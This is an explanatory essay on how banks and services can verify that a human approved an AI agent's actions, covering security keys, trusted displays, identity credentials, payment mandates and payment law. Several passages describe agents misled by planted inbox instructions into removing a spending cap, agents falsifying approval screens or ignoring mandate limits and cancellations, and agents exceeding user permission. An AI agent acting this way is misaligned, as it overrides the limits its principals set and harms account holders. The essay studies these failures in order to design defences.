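In an article on Yubico's website, Kaul, of IBM Consulting, describes a joint system from IBM, Auth0 and Yubico. An IBM agent proposes an action, and a "consent engine" decides from the company's policies whether a human must approve it. If so, Auth0 contacts the responsible person through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, a standard for sending an approval request outside the session that needs it. The request gives details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". The person reviews them and, for the most sensitive actions, taps a YubiKey, a Yubico security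 key.

Kaul claims that the tap proves that a specific, verified human authorised the action, and that nobody can replay it or manipulate it remotely. However, Kaul doesn't say whether the key signs the transfer's details or only an ordinary sign-in challenge. If it signs only the challenge, the link between the tap and the $500,000 would exist only in Auth0's records. Kaul also doesn't say which device shows the details. If they appear on a phone outside the agent's control, the person can detect a false payee. If they appear in a browser on the agent's laptop, the agent can alter them, even though the request arrived by a separate route.

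Yubico went further in July 2026 with version 5.8 of the YubiKey's firmware, which supports CTAP 2.3, the latest version of the protocol computers use to talk to security keys, and includes a preview of a new signing feature. Yubico's *Security key capabilities* describes the feature as a way to sign raw data with hardware-backed keys. An ordinary passkey signature covers the challenge only as part of a larger package of sign-in data, but with the new feature a service could have the key sign a payment description directly.

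According to Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview*, each signature requires a touch, and anyone with the public key can verify it using standard software. A single touch at setup also lets a service derive any number of further public keys that outsiders can't link to one another. This would help an approver keep two suppliers from discovering that they were dealing with the same person. Yubico still labels the feature early access.

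The same software supports Secure Payment Confirmation, a web standard in which the browser shows the payee and amount and includes them in the data that the key signs. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* lists both features under a heading that includes "Agentic approval". Both can bind a signature to an action, but neither adds a screen to the key, so the agent's laptop still displays the request that the account holder sees.

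A touch on a screenless key proves only that somebody touched it while it was waiting to sign a specific action. The publicity goes further. Yubico promotes the new version as a way to verify human intent, and a Tech Times article that the FIDO Alliance excerpts on its website claims that a touch proves "a human consciously authorized that specific action". Proving that also requires a trusted display.

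iProov, a company that checks faces for signs of life, has taken a different approach with its Human Approval and Presence Specification, or HAPS. McConvey (2026), in *iProov's experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, explains that the proposed protocol would link an action, described in a form that software can process, to a provider's statement that a human was present and approved it. The free release includes test data and part of a reference program, as Gadgets Magazine's *iProov publishes HAPS framework for human approval of AI agent actions* (2026) reports. In October, iProov (2026) launched what it calls the first HAPS-compliant service, with connections to two products that control agents' access to other software.

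HAPS aims to bind the approval to the action. But the service receives a provider's assertion, so it has to trust the provider's account of who was present and what they approved. The machine-readable action also has to be turned into text that a person can understand. If the agent's laptop produced that text, even a perfect face scan wouldn't prevent someone from approving a misdescribed payment. A bank using HAPS for the invoice would need the provider to show the payee and amount on a screen outside the agent's control.

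*OASNT* (2026), another draft internet standard, defines an approval token with separate hashes of the action to be executed and the disclosure that the human read. An investigator could use the two hashes to find out whether the wording matched the action. But the second hash is only as reliable as the software that supplies it. An agent that controlled the display could supply the hash of an accurate description and show the account holder a different description.

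Kodathala and colleagues instead prevent the agent from writing the approval request. Their gateway, which runs on a separate computer, writes the request from the same description that it hashes and sends it to the user's phone. The agent may add an explanation, but only in a box marked as untrusted. After the phone's passkey signs, the gateway executes its own stored copy of the action. In tests that used simulated approvers and language models instead of people, misdescribed actions were much easier to catch when trusted code wrote the requests. The design assumes that the agent cannot reach the gateway or the phone, so it would not protect an account holder who let the agent operate the phone.

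The hardware maker Foundation has demonstrated an approval app for its dedicated device, the Passport Prime. The device shows who is asking for approval, the action, the expiry time and any warnings, and the human approves or refuses on the same device. The demonstration runs on a simulator of the device. For a real invoice, the bank would also need an attestation that the approval key belonged to a genuine Passport Prime and not to a copy of the simulator on the agent's laptop.

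## Approvers who lend or sell their presence

A trusted display protects an account holder who wants to check each payment, but some account holders would rather let the agent answer the prompts. They may find the prompts tedious, or they may plan to dispute a payment later and blame the agent. Letting the agent answer is the agent-approval form of terrorist fraud, in which a key holder knowingly helps an accomplice pass a distance check.

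*Lending* means willingly letting another person or an agent use one's device, key or presence. An approver might share a copy of the signing key, enrol a second device for the agent, hand the enrolled phone to an assistant, or accept pay to approve whatever requests arrive.

People can also lend their approval without realising it. Circle, a payments company, offers wallets from which an AI agent can spend cryptocurrency up to a daily cap, and it emails the owner a one-time code before changing the cap. An owner who lets the agent read their email therefore also lets it approve the change. Breckenridge and colleagues set a $10 cap, planted messages posing as the operator's instructions in the inbox, and asked agents built on ten language models only to summarise it. They ran each model 50 times. Seven of the ten removed the cap at least once, while the Claude models in the test never did.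 Circle now warns owners not to give an agent unrestricted access to their email. Breckenridge and colleagues consider the warning sensible but point out that it depends on owners following it, because the service doesn't enforce it.

### Weak and strong guarantees

Breckenridge and colleagues call an approval system's guarantee *weak* if the system meets the conditions of Theorem 7 when the approver is honest. They call it *strong* if the system still meets them when the approver uses every setting and function of the device to let an agent approve alone. With only the weak guarantee, the bank can't distinguish the approver's own approvals from those of an agent the approver has willingly allowed to approve alone.

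The strong guarantee requires a device whose protections the owner cannot bypass. A fingerprint requirement adds little if the owner can switch it off in the settings, and a screen is not private if the owner can mirror it to the agent's laptop. A bank card reader gives only the weak guarantee because the owner can let the agent use the card and tell it the PIN.

The signing key is the hardest part, because the bank can never see whether a second copy exists. Without attestation, the bank has no guarantee that a genuine device generated the key or that the owner can't export it. If an attestation shows that the device is genuine but the owner can export the key, the bank has to rely on the owner's honesty. A dishonest owner can give a copy to the agent, which can then sign without the device, its screen or anyone's fingerprint. Only a key that the owner cannot export prevents this, and the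 attestation has to include that restriction, because the bank can't infer it from the manufacturer's name alone.

A backup phrase makes a key exportable. Many cryptocurrency wallets show their owner a list of words from which another wallet can recreate the keys if the first is lost, but anyone else who has the words can recreate them too. The same device can also hold a key that can't be exported. A Ledger owner can restore cryptocurrency keys from a phrase, but the Countersign app signs with a different key that never leaves the Ledger's secure chip.

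Enrolling a second authenticator can have the same effect without copying anything. If the bank lets customers add an authenticator that runs in software, the owner can add one that the agent controls. The agent then no longer needs the first device, even though that device is as secure as before. The bank can prevent this by requiring the same attestation from every device it enrols and refusing fallbacks such as texted codes. Push-approval apps include these fallbacks because ordinary sign-in systems are designed for trusted users, who need a way back in after losing a phone.

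The strong guarantee covers lending one's presence to software but not to other people. Under the definitions, a person who performs a physical act that lets a request through has approved it, so someone who presents a finger 500 times a day without reading anything still counts as a human in the loop. The model also doesn't cover an owner who hands the phone to somebody else. Breckenridge and colleagues say that only a biometric check on every approval would prevent this handover.

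They also concede that a determined owner could build a machine to operate the device. Such an owner could hardly claim that the agent had acted without their knowledge. For a bank, this accountability may be the main benefit. A dishonest account holder can still approve a fraudulent $4,800 payment, but can't plausibly blame a compromised agent for the approval.

### Keys to copy and keys to rent

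Kelkar, Babel and colleagues (2024), in *Complete Knowledge*, see a danger in the kind of key that the strong guarantee requires. The cryptographer Ari Juels is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is not between rival groups.

The concern is clearest with votes in some online organisations, known as DAOs, where members vote by signing with their cryptocurrency keys. A member who sold a vote by giving the buyer the key would also let the buyer empty the member's account. The buyer would be at risk too, because the member could keep a copy of the key and vote the other way.

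Secure hardware can solve both problems by holding the key and enforcing a contract. For example, the contract might let the buyer sign only votes, and only until Friday, while preventing the member from taking the key out. A key under such rules is called *encumbered*. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a wallet platform meant to show that it is unsafe to assume one person or organisation controls each private key.

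A *proof of complete knowledge* shows that a key's owner has seen the whole private key, or could have, and is meant to exclude rented keys. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) suggests that applications require this proof for every key that requests access. A rental wallet can't produce it without letting the key leave the wallet, and the renter can then no longer be sure that the rental rules will be followed.

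The proof has to convince a service without revealing the key to it. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) explains that the prover must calculate a huge number of hashes. The security argument assumes that locked hardware, or a group of computers that each hold part of the key, could calculate only a fraction of them. The prover must then know the inputs for the rest in the clear, and those inputs are enough to reconstruct the key. This takes so much computation that earlier designs proposed using outdated Bitcoin-mining machines. SPoCK makes the prover calculate the hashes one after another, which gives useful security with far fewer of them and could make ordinary hardware sufficient. A variant that needs a lot of memory protects better against secure hardware.

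Both papers can be right because borrowers have different needs. A vote buyer needs assurance that the seller can't also use the key, and complete knowledge removes that assurance. An agent that needs one approval for $4,800 can use a plain copy of the key, regardless of who else can sign. A proof that the account holder could extract the key would therefore alarm the bank.

No single key can satisfy both requirements, because one requires the key to be exportable and the other forbids it. The bank should choose the key that can't leave its hardware, but it also has to check whose rules that hardware enforces. A certificate stating only that the key can't leave its hardware could describe a key in a rental wallet or one in the account holder's phone. The certificate that Countersign requires on Android also shows whose rules apply, so a renter can't add a rule allowing the agent to sign until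 Friday and has to pay the account holder to present a finger each time.

### World ID and delegated agents

A *proof of personhood* shows a service that someone is a distinct human being, usually without showing which one. The best-known system is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. World scans a person's irises to establish that they are unique, then issues a credential called a World ID. It also accepts some identity documents, but as of October 2026 only people from 17 countries could use them.

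Uniqueness adds a limit per person. One worker at a solver farm can answer thousands of CAPTCHAs but can obtain only one World ID, so the farm would have to recruit more people instead of buying more hours from the same workers. For example, if a shop allowed one hat per World ID, a customer who sent ten agents would still get only one hat.

This is useful for ticket sales and sign-up bonuses, where the danger is one person posing as many. The bank, however, needs to know that the approver is the account holder, and a credential designed to hide its owner's identity doesn't establish that by itself. The bank could record a customer's World ID at enrolment and check for the same one later, but then it would be using the credential much as it uses an ordinary key.

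World promotes delegation as a feature. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026) reports that AgentKit, a set of tools for developers, lets verified people delegate their World ID to an agent. World calls the result a "human-backed agent". Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, describes a version in which the user connects their proof to a service called ToolRouter, generates an access key and links the agent, which can then show websites that a verified human backs it.

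The connection is evidence that someone linked the agent, not that they agreed to a particular purchase. If instructions hidden in an invoice later made the agent act against its user's interests, the agent would still have a genuine proof of human backing. This doesn't defeat World's purpose for AgentKit, which is to separate agents that represent people from anonymous swarms of bots.

World has a separate package for asking a human about an agent's action, but Breckenridge and colleagues found that the agent writes the description that the World app displays. They also examined two optional checks. In the first, a hardware-backed key in the phone signs the service's nonce to show that a genuine app on a genuine phone produced the answer. A service that doesn't require this check can't exclude an authenticator that the owner registered for the agent. In the second, the app compares a live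 selfie with the picture stored with the credential. The agent can skip this comparison because its own platform has to request it and the proof doesn't record whether it happened.

A draft specification would have the phone's key sign whether a biometric check took place. Breckenridge and colleagues conclude that World's app would reach the strong guarantee for actions registered in advance if a service required both that signature and the evidence about the app. World is already approaching banks, and Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports on tools that combine liveness checks, credentials and agent verification. To use such tools to approve payments, a bank would have to find out whether the signed answer records the liveness check and the payment, or only that a person has a World ID.

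### Identities for hire

Some people already sell their presence. For years, North Korean computer specialists have taken remote jobs at American companies under other people's names, with paid help from US residents.

In November 2025 the US Justice Department announced that three Americans had pleaded guilty to providing their identities to such workers between 2019 and 2022. They received the employers' laptops at home, installed software that let the workers control them from abroad, and helped the workers get through the employers' vetting. Two of the Americans appeared for drug tests in the workers' place. The companies paid about $1.28 million in salaries, most of which went overseas. One lender, a serving soldier, received at least $51,397, and another earned at least $3,450, or about $90 a month if spread over the whole scheme.

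The employers had something like an enrolled device. They had chosen the laptop, shipped it to an American address and could see it connect from there, but the person using it was on another continent. Some hosts used more than remote-access software. The Justice Department describes a group that hosted hundreds of company computers and attached switches that let the overseas workers operate the keyboard, mouse and screen.

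The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income* describes Upworksell.com, a website where overseas workers could buy or rent stolen identities. Its operator, Oleksandr Didenko, managed as many as 871 identities and paid Americans to host computers. According to the Justice Department, one customer who was unhappy with Didenko's laptop farm in Virginia had him send the computer to a competitor in Arizona. The hosts were willing lenders, unlike the people whose stolen identities he rented out.

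Matthew Knoot of Nashville came closest to selling approvals. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* says he logged on to the companies' laptops himself before handing control to a worker in China, and received $15,100 for his help. He was accused of hosting the laptops and of unauthorised access, not of answering approval prompts. But a host who will log on to a laptop for money, or take a drug test in someone else's name, would probably also touch a security key.

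Courts have punished the hosts severely. Knoot and another host sentenced the same month each received 18 months in prison. They were the seventh and eighth hosts sentenced in five months. The Arizona competitor, Christina Chapman, received eight and a half years. The business continued despite these sentences. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, reports that in September 2026 investigators targeted more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices.

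### The price of a stranger and the price of one approver

If a service accepted any live human, hired presence would cost roughly 0.4 cents per approval. Suppose a worker earns $2 an hour and completes ten approvals a minute, the most that A-Tag allows. At 600 approvals an hour, 1,000 approvals cost $3.33 in wages. If a $60 phone lasts for 100,000 approvals, it adds $0.60 per 1,000. The total of $3.93 per 1,000 is close to the upper end of what solver farms charged for CAPTCHA answers in 2023.

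The figures are assumptions and leave out recruitment, rent and profit, but as with CAPTCHA tokens, no plausible correction would matter to someone redirecting a $4,800 payment. Requiring a fingerprint sensor and a secure chip hardly changes the price if the sensor accepts anyone's fingerprint.

Once an account holder has enrolled a key, the bank accepts only signatures from that key, so hired strangers can't produce a valid one. The attacker has to deceive the account holder, get hold of the device and whatever unlocks it, or persuade the account holder to sell their approval.

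The seller's price depends mainly on what they expect to lose. If *q* is the probability that the loss falls on them and *L* is its size, they should want at least

*qL*.

An account holder who saw a 10% chance of bearing the whole $4,800 loss would ask for at least $480, about 120,000 times the price of a stranger's touch. But if the bank refunded every customer who blamed an agent, that chance, *q*, would be close to zero. The account holder could then approve the payment, demand a refund and share the proceeds with the attacker. The refund policy would then affect the price more than the sensor does.

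Large organisations are more exposed because the attacker can choose among sellers. Suppose any of 200 employees may approve a payment, and each independently has a 1% chance of being willing to sell. The chance that at least one will sell is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the company instead required approval from two particular employees, the chance that both would sell would be one in 10,000. In practice, employees' willingness to sell is not independent, since colleagues can recruit each other, but naming the approvers still helps much more than improving the fingerprint reader.

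### The costs of preventing lending

A biometric check on every approval makes it harder for an account holder to hand the phone to an assistant, but the account holder could still register the assistant's finger before enrolling the phone with the bank. To establish whose finger or face it is, the bank needs its own reference to compare with, such as a picture taken at a branch.

Storing customers' faces at the bank puts their privacy at serious risk, because a customer can replace a stolen security key but not a stolen face, and the stored faces attract thieves. Checking the face inside the phone avoids this collection, but the bank must then rely on whatever the owner registered there. For a $40 invoice, the bank should probably accept the phone's result. It could reserve its own comparison for the first payment to a new supplier or for amounts large enough to make a bribe worthwhile.

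Rate limits are cheaper and reveal less. If each enrolled person could approve 20 actions a day, a worker completing 600 an hour would use up 30 people's allowances every hour. This would seriously hamper, but not necessarily stop, a farm that needs large numbers of approvals. A broker with 871 enrolled identities, the number Didenko managed, could still sell 17,420 approvals a day. A limit on the number of approvals does nothing to stop a single redirected payment. A daily limit on the amount is more useful because it caps what one bribed approver can give away.

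Holding approvers liable makes selling an approval riskier, but it can also punish people who sold nothing. A signature from an attested device looks the same whether the account holder took a bribe, was threatened, or misread the screen. If a bank treated every such signature as conclusive, it would shift the cost of its own mistakes onto customers. It seems fairer to treat the signature as strong evidence that the agent did not sign by itself, and to let the customer prove other defences, such as having been threatened or having misread the screen.

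Strict rules also exclude customers who can't use a fingerprint or face sensor, or who don't own a phone that can provide the necessary attestation. A bank that required a World ID would turn away most of its customers, because World has struggled to get ordinary internet users to sign up (Axios, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026).

Much lending is also harmless. A disabled customer may rely on a carer to operate the phone, and a company's owner may want the bookkeeper to approve routine invoices. If the bank offers no proper way to arrange this, people will share PINs and devices, and the bank's records will name the wrong person. The bank would do better to let the account holder appoint the bookkeeper as a second approver with their own device and a spending limit. It would then know who approved each payment, and the account holder could withdraw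 the permission without replacing a key.

Lost devices are the most ordinary drawback. Countersign deliberately offers no way to recover a signing key, because anything that could restore it on another device could also give it to an agent. An owner who loses a phone has to enrol a new one, and the bank has to make that enrolment as strict as the first. If a link in an email is enough, an agent that can read the mailbox can report the phone lost and start enrolling a replacement. The account holder can avoid a long interruption by enrolling two devices at the start. This preserves the strong guarantee as long as both meet the same requirements, but it means buying a second phone or hardware wallet that will rarely be used.

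## The difference between a human being present and having authorised the action

Suppose the account holder has a phone with a trusted display and a signing key that can't leave the device. They never lend the phone out, and it shows the $4,800 payment before asking for a fingerprint. The bank then has about the best evidence of approval that current devices can supply, but it still doesn't know whether the account holder read the screen or was being threatened.

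### Six conditions for authorisation

For a payment that an agent requests, authorisation breaks down into six conditions.

| Condition | Evidence the bank can hold | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A live human acted | A user-presence flag or liveness result from an attested device | Whether a machine operated the device |
| The human was entitled to decide | An enrolment record, a list of approvers and their limits, a biometric match | Whether someone else used the device, or the approver has since lost the role |
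| The act referred to this payment | A signature over the payment details from a device with a trusted display | Little, if the device works as attested |
| The human understood the payment | The displayed wording, the time on screen, answers to questions | Whether the person read the wording, and whether they were right about the payee |
| The human was free to refuse | A working refusal button, earlier refusals, a chance to cancel later | Threats and pressure outside the bank's view |
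| The bank executed what the human approved | A comparison of the signed details with the executed payment | What happened elsewhere, if the action continued at another company |

The conditions are independent. A bookkeeper with a $5,000 approval limit can carefully read, understand and freely approve a request for $48,000, but the company still hasn't authorised the payment.

A tamper-proof log isn't enough to meet the last condition. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a signed record that travels with a task as one agent passes it to another. The record names the human, states in free text what they authorised and gains a signed entry at every handover. Anyone with the issuer's public key can detect an altered entry. However, the protocol doesn't test whether an action fits the stated purpose, and Dalugoda acknowledges that a misled agent could add a validly signed entry with a false summary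 of what it was doing. The bank therefore has to compare the action with the stated purpose itself.

Devices and records can largely show whether a signature covers a payment and whether the bank executed that payment. But the bank has only indirect evidence of whether the person understood the payment and acted freely, because these depend on the person's mind and surroundings.

### Why presence cannot establish authorisation

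The limits of this indirect evidence follow from a short argument.

1. The bank sees only messages and the times at which they arrive.
2. If two situations produce the same messages at the same times, no rule can tell them apart.
3. An attentive, free approval and a careless, deceived or coerced one can produce the same messages at the same times.
4. Evidence of presence alone therefore cannot establish authorisation.

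The "messages" in the first premise have to include everything the bank can observe, such as the account's history, the phone's enrolment record and whatever a clerk notices at a branch. Some of these observations help, as when a clerk notices that a customer may be frightened. A bank's server receives the same signature whether the customer is frightened or calm.

The second premise is a matter of logic. A decision rule turns observations into "accept" or "refuse", so it treats identical observations identically. A rule that uses random numbers would accept both cases with the same probability. The premise also has a weaker version for situations that look similar but not identical. Let *A* be an attentive approval and *B* a careless one. For any set of possible observations, compare the probability that *A* produces one of them with the probability that *B* does, and let *δ* be the largest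 such difference. Then every rule satisfies

|P(accept | *A*) − P(accept | *B*)| ≤ *δ*.

If *δ* is 0.6, a rule that accepts every attentive approval must also accept at least 40% of the careless ones.

A bank could try to make the third premise false by asking for more evidence. People who don't read a request usually answer sooner, so the bank could refuse any approval that arrives within three seconds. If 70% of careless approvals and 10% of attentive ones were that quick (these figures are invented), the rule would catch most of the careless ones and annoy some careful customers. It would catch fewer once people learned about it, because anyone can wait three seconds without reading. Timing is also little help in detecting deception, because an account holder can study a doctored invoice for as long as a genuine one.

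Comprehension questions test more than presence. If the bank asks for the last four digits of the payee's account, a person who never looked at the screen can't answer. But someone can copy the digits from the phone without considering whose account it is. A customer who has been deceived about who owns the account will also answer correctly, as will one acting under threat.

To guard against threats, the bank could give the customer a second PIN that appears to approve the payment but secretly raises an alarm. The bank could then tell a coerced approval from a willing one, provided the customer dares to use the second PIN and the attacker doesn't find out. The bank could also hold payments for a day and notify the account holder by a route the agent can't block. A deceived customer would then have time to phone the supplier, but a careless one might ignore the notice too, and honest suppliers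 would wait longer for their money.

These measures can still provide evidence that a human authorised an action, but the argument rules out certainty. How strong the evidence from an approval is depends on how people behave.

### Evidence on habitual approval

Researchers measured attention to security prompts long before agents existed. In *Android Permissions*, Felt and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. Before installing an app, users at the time saw a list of the permissions it requested. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the list. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

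People don't dismiss every prompt, though. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users continued past about 70% of warnings about a website's encryption certificate, while Firefox users continued past about 10% of warnings about malware and phishing.

Agents can ask for approval dozens of times in an afternoon. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. A perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless, so that rate doesn't prove inattention.

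To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

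Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so an account holder about to spend $4,800 may take more care. Even so, the prompts in the experiment were accurate, so an agent that could wait until the approver was tired wouldn't need to falsify the display to get a bad request approved.

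A rough calculation shows how little such an approval tells a service. Suppose people approve 97% of harmless requests and 86.4% of dangerous ones, combining the rate from real use with the rate from the experiment. If one request in 100 is dangerous, the chance that an approved request is dangerous is

(0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.9%.

The approval has reduced the risk from 1% to 0.9%.

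Requiring a second approver means the bank must receive two signatures instead of one. Dalugoda's protocol supports this by having one person's signed record refer to the other's. If each person misses 86.4% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and they decide independently, together they will catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. Catching 90% would take 16 such people. But two approvers who read the same doctored invoice aren't deciding independently. The second approver is much more useful if they check something the first one didn't, for example by phoning the supplier at the number in the original contract.

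People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks, but 3% of individual prompts. They probably rejected some plans over quality rather than safety, but the rejections show that they were reading the plans. This is an argument for asking people to approve a few rules instead of a long series of actions.

### Presence and authorisation in four combinations

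An account holder who reads a $4,800 payment request on a trusted display and freely approves it is present and has authorised the payment. An account holder who touches a security key because of a false sign-in notice is present but has not authorised the payment, and neither has a hired stranger or a bookkeeper who exceeds their approval limit.

When an agent approves its own payment with a code from the account holder's mailbox, no human is present and nobody has authorised the payment. But a payment can be authorised with no human present. If the account holder signed a rule in January that lets the agent pay a supplier every month, that rule authorises the March payment even if the account holder is asleep when the agent makes it.

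If the bank required a touch for every payment, it would stop the agent with access to the mailbox, but it would also delay payment of the March invoice until the account holder woke up. The bank would still accept the touch that followed the false sign-in notice.

A *standing mandate* is permission given in advance for any action within stated limits. Direct debits have worked this way for decades. Claude Code users can give similar permission by writing rules that let some commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, about half of the tool's active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026, and many of these rules in practice allowed almost any command.

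Software can instead infer from a conversation what the user has permitted. Anthropic's automated checker does this, and an early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to exceed its permission. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not permitted it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the checker finds "approval-shaped evidence" without checking whether the consent covers the action's full effects. A formal mandate avoids this guesswork by stating the limits in fields that ordinary software can check.

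### Standing mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance to develop as a standard. The protocol uses two signed documents. A *checkout mandate* shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a *payment mandate* shows the payment companies how it may pay. Either can be *closed*, covering one finalised purchase, or *open*, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find.

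AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has a *human-present* mode and a *human-not-present* mode. In the *human-present* mode, the customer sees the final purchase and approves the closed mandates.

1. The agent repeats the task back to the customer and drafts the open mandates.
2. A *trusted surface*, which is a display program that contains no language model, shows the customer the limits, obtains consent and signs. The mandates include the agent's public key, so no other program can use them.
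3. The customer leaves. The agent assembles an order, and the merchant signs a description of its contents and price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order and sends them on together with the customer's open ones.
5. The merchant checks the order against the customer's limits, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment. Both reject any limit they don't recognise.
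6. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the limits on an agent's purchases can cover the merchant, items, amount, payment method, dates, number of repetitions and total budget. A merchant that is unsure whether an order fits the request can require the customer to come back and confirm it. The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and rely on the limits to cap the damage.

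For the supplier in the invoice example, the account holder might allow payments of up to *M* = $5,000, no more than *N* = 12 of them, and a total budget of *B* = $40,000. The most that a hostile agent could spend is then

min(*B*, *N* × *M*) = $40,000.

A payment to the account ending in 9047 should fail because the payee is wrong. However, AP2 identifies a payee by an identifier, a name and sometimes a website, so the bank would have to link those details to the account ending in 2210. A false invoice from the real supplier would satisfy every limit.

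The $40,000 cap works only if someone tracks the total spent. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again until it has received a rejection, but a hostile agent could ignore that rule. Ordinary software that controls the agent's key can enforce it, and the payment companies may refuse overlapping requests, but the protocol doesn't require them to. A bank should therefore keep its own running total.

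The trusted surface is also less trustworthy than its name suggests. It may be part of the agent's own app, and in one version of the protocol the company that provides the agent signs for the customer. The merchant then relies on that company's word that the customer saw the limits and agreed. On a laptop the agent fully controls, this arrangement fails for the same reason as an approval button in the agent's own window.

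### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to give the parties to a purchase the same evidence of what the customer authorised. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, arranges this evidence in layers.

1. A credential provider, such as a bank, signs a credential that contains the public key of the customer's device. It lasts about a year.
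2. The customer's device signs either a final purchase, which stays valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of limits and the agent's public key, valid for between 24 hours and 30 days.
3. If the customer signed limits, the agent signs the final purchase. One part goes to the payment network and another to the merchant, and both expire after about five minutes.

Anyone checking a purchase can follow the signatures from the agent back to the customer, and each company sees only the details it needs. In Mastercard's example, the customer asks for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a particular shop. Software can enforce the price limit and the choice of shop, but the specification treats brand, colour and size as background information, so the agent could buy a racket of the wrong size without breaking any enforceable limit.

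The limits also describe only the purchase. A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, points out that they don't cover circumstances at the time of execution, such as whether the funding source still has enough money. The draft proposes a new family of limits to cover these.

An account holder who approves a standing mandate has to understand a rule instead of each payment. They are more likely to read one rule carefully than the fiftieth prompt of the day, but a rule's consequences are harder to foresee than those of a single payment. They may also change their mind or leave the company before a 30-day mandate expires. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent provide a way to manage active mandates, but an agent acting against its user's interests could ignore a cancellation, so the bank should let the account holder cancel directly.

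Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, lists three questions that anyone resolving a dispute must answer: what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Signed mandates can provide good evidence on the last two. They show what the user authorised only if the user saw and understood what the device signed. Both specifications leave dispute resolution to others.

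### Authentication and authorisation in payment law

Long before AI agents, courts and legislators had to separate proof that a customer acted from proof that the customer consented. Under Article 64 of EU Directive 2015/2366, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Consent can cover a single payment or a series, so a standing mandate can qualify.

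If a customer denies having authorised a payment, Article 72(1) requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical failure. Under Article 72(2), the recorded use of a payment instrument is "not necessarily" enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment, or that the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank must supply supporting evidence to prove fraud or gross negligence. A bank and a business customer can agree that Article 72 doesn't apply, although countries may give very small businesses the same protection as consumers.

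The rule allows for cases where a genuine card, PIN or key produces a correct record without the payer's consent. Two versions of the redirected invoice leave the bank with the same signature over the same payment. In the first, the account holder touches a screenless key because the laptop displays a false sign-in notice. They never consented to a payment, so they have a good case that it was unauthorised, and the bank would normally have to refund it unless the account holder had been grossly negligent. In the second, the account holder reads a doctored invoice and knowingly approves $4,800 to the account ending in 9047. They consented to that payment, although they were deceived about who owned the account.

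The UK Supreme Court considered the case of a deceived customer in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). In 2018, fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband that they were helping an official investigation and had to move their savings to safe accounts. She instructed Barclays to send £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates in two payments, and confirmed them when the bank telephoned. Her identity, her presence and the payment details were never in doubt.

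A Barclays customer argued that the bank should have recognised the signs of fraud and held back her payments. The court rejected this argument because a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's instructions, and when the customer personally gives a clear instruction, the bank doesn't have to question whether it is wise. The court left open a narrower claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

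The judgment distinguished this from earlier cases about instructions from a customer's agent, such as a company director who is stealing from the company. A bank with reasonable grounds to suspect such an agent must check before it pays, because the agent may have no real authority from the customer. Those cases concerned human agents, but the reasoning seems to fit AI agents too, so a bank that receives a suspicious request from one would need to find out whether the customer authorised it. *Philipp* suggests that the bank may go ahead once the customer has personally confirmed the payment.

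Calling a payment authorised doesn't decide who should bear the loss. Since October 2024, UK payment companies have had to reimburse many victims of this kind of fraud for up to £85,000 per claim, even though the victims authorised the payments. The scheme covers only domestic transfers, so it would not have covered Philipp's payments abroad.

The EU is moving in a similar direction. The European Commission proposed a Payment Services Regulation in 2023 to replace much of the directive, and the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on it in November 2025. Under the agreement, a payment company must refund a customer deceived by a fraudster posing as that company, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and the company. The directive still applies until the regulation is formally adopted and its transition period ends.

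### Responsibility for an approval given without attention

An account holder who approves a correctly displayed payment without reading it hasn't authorised it in the full sense, because they don't know what they agreed to. They may still be responsible for it.

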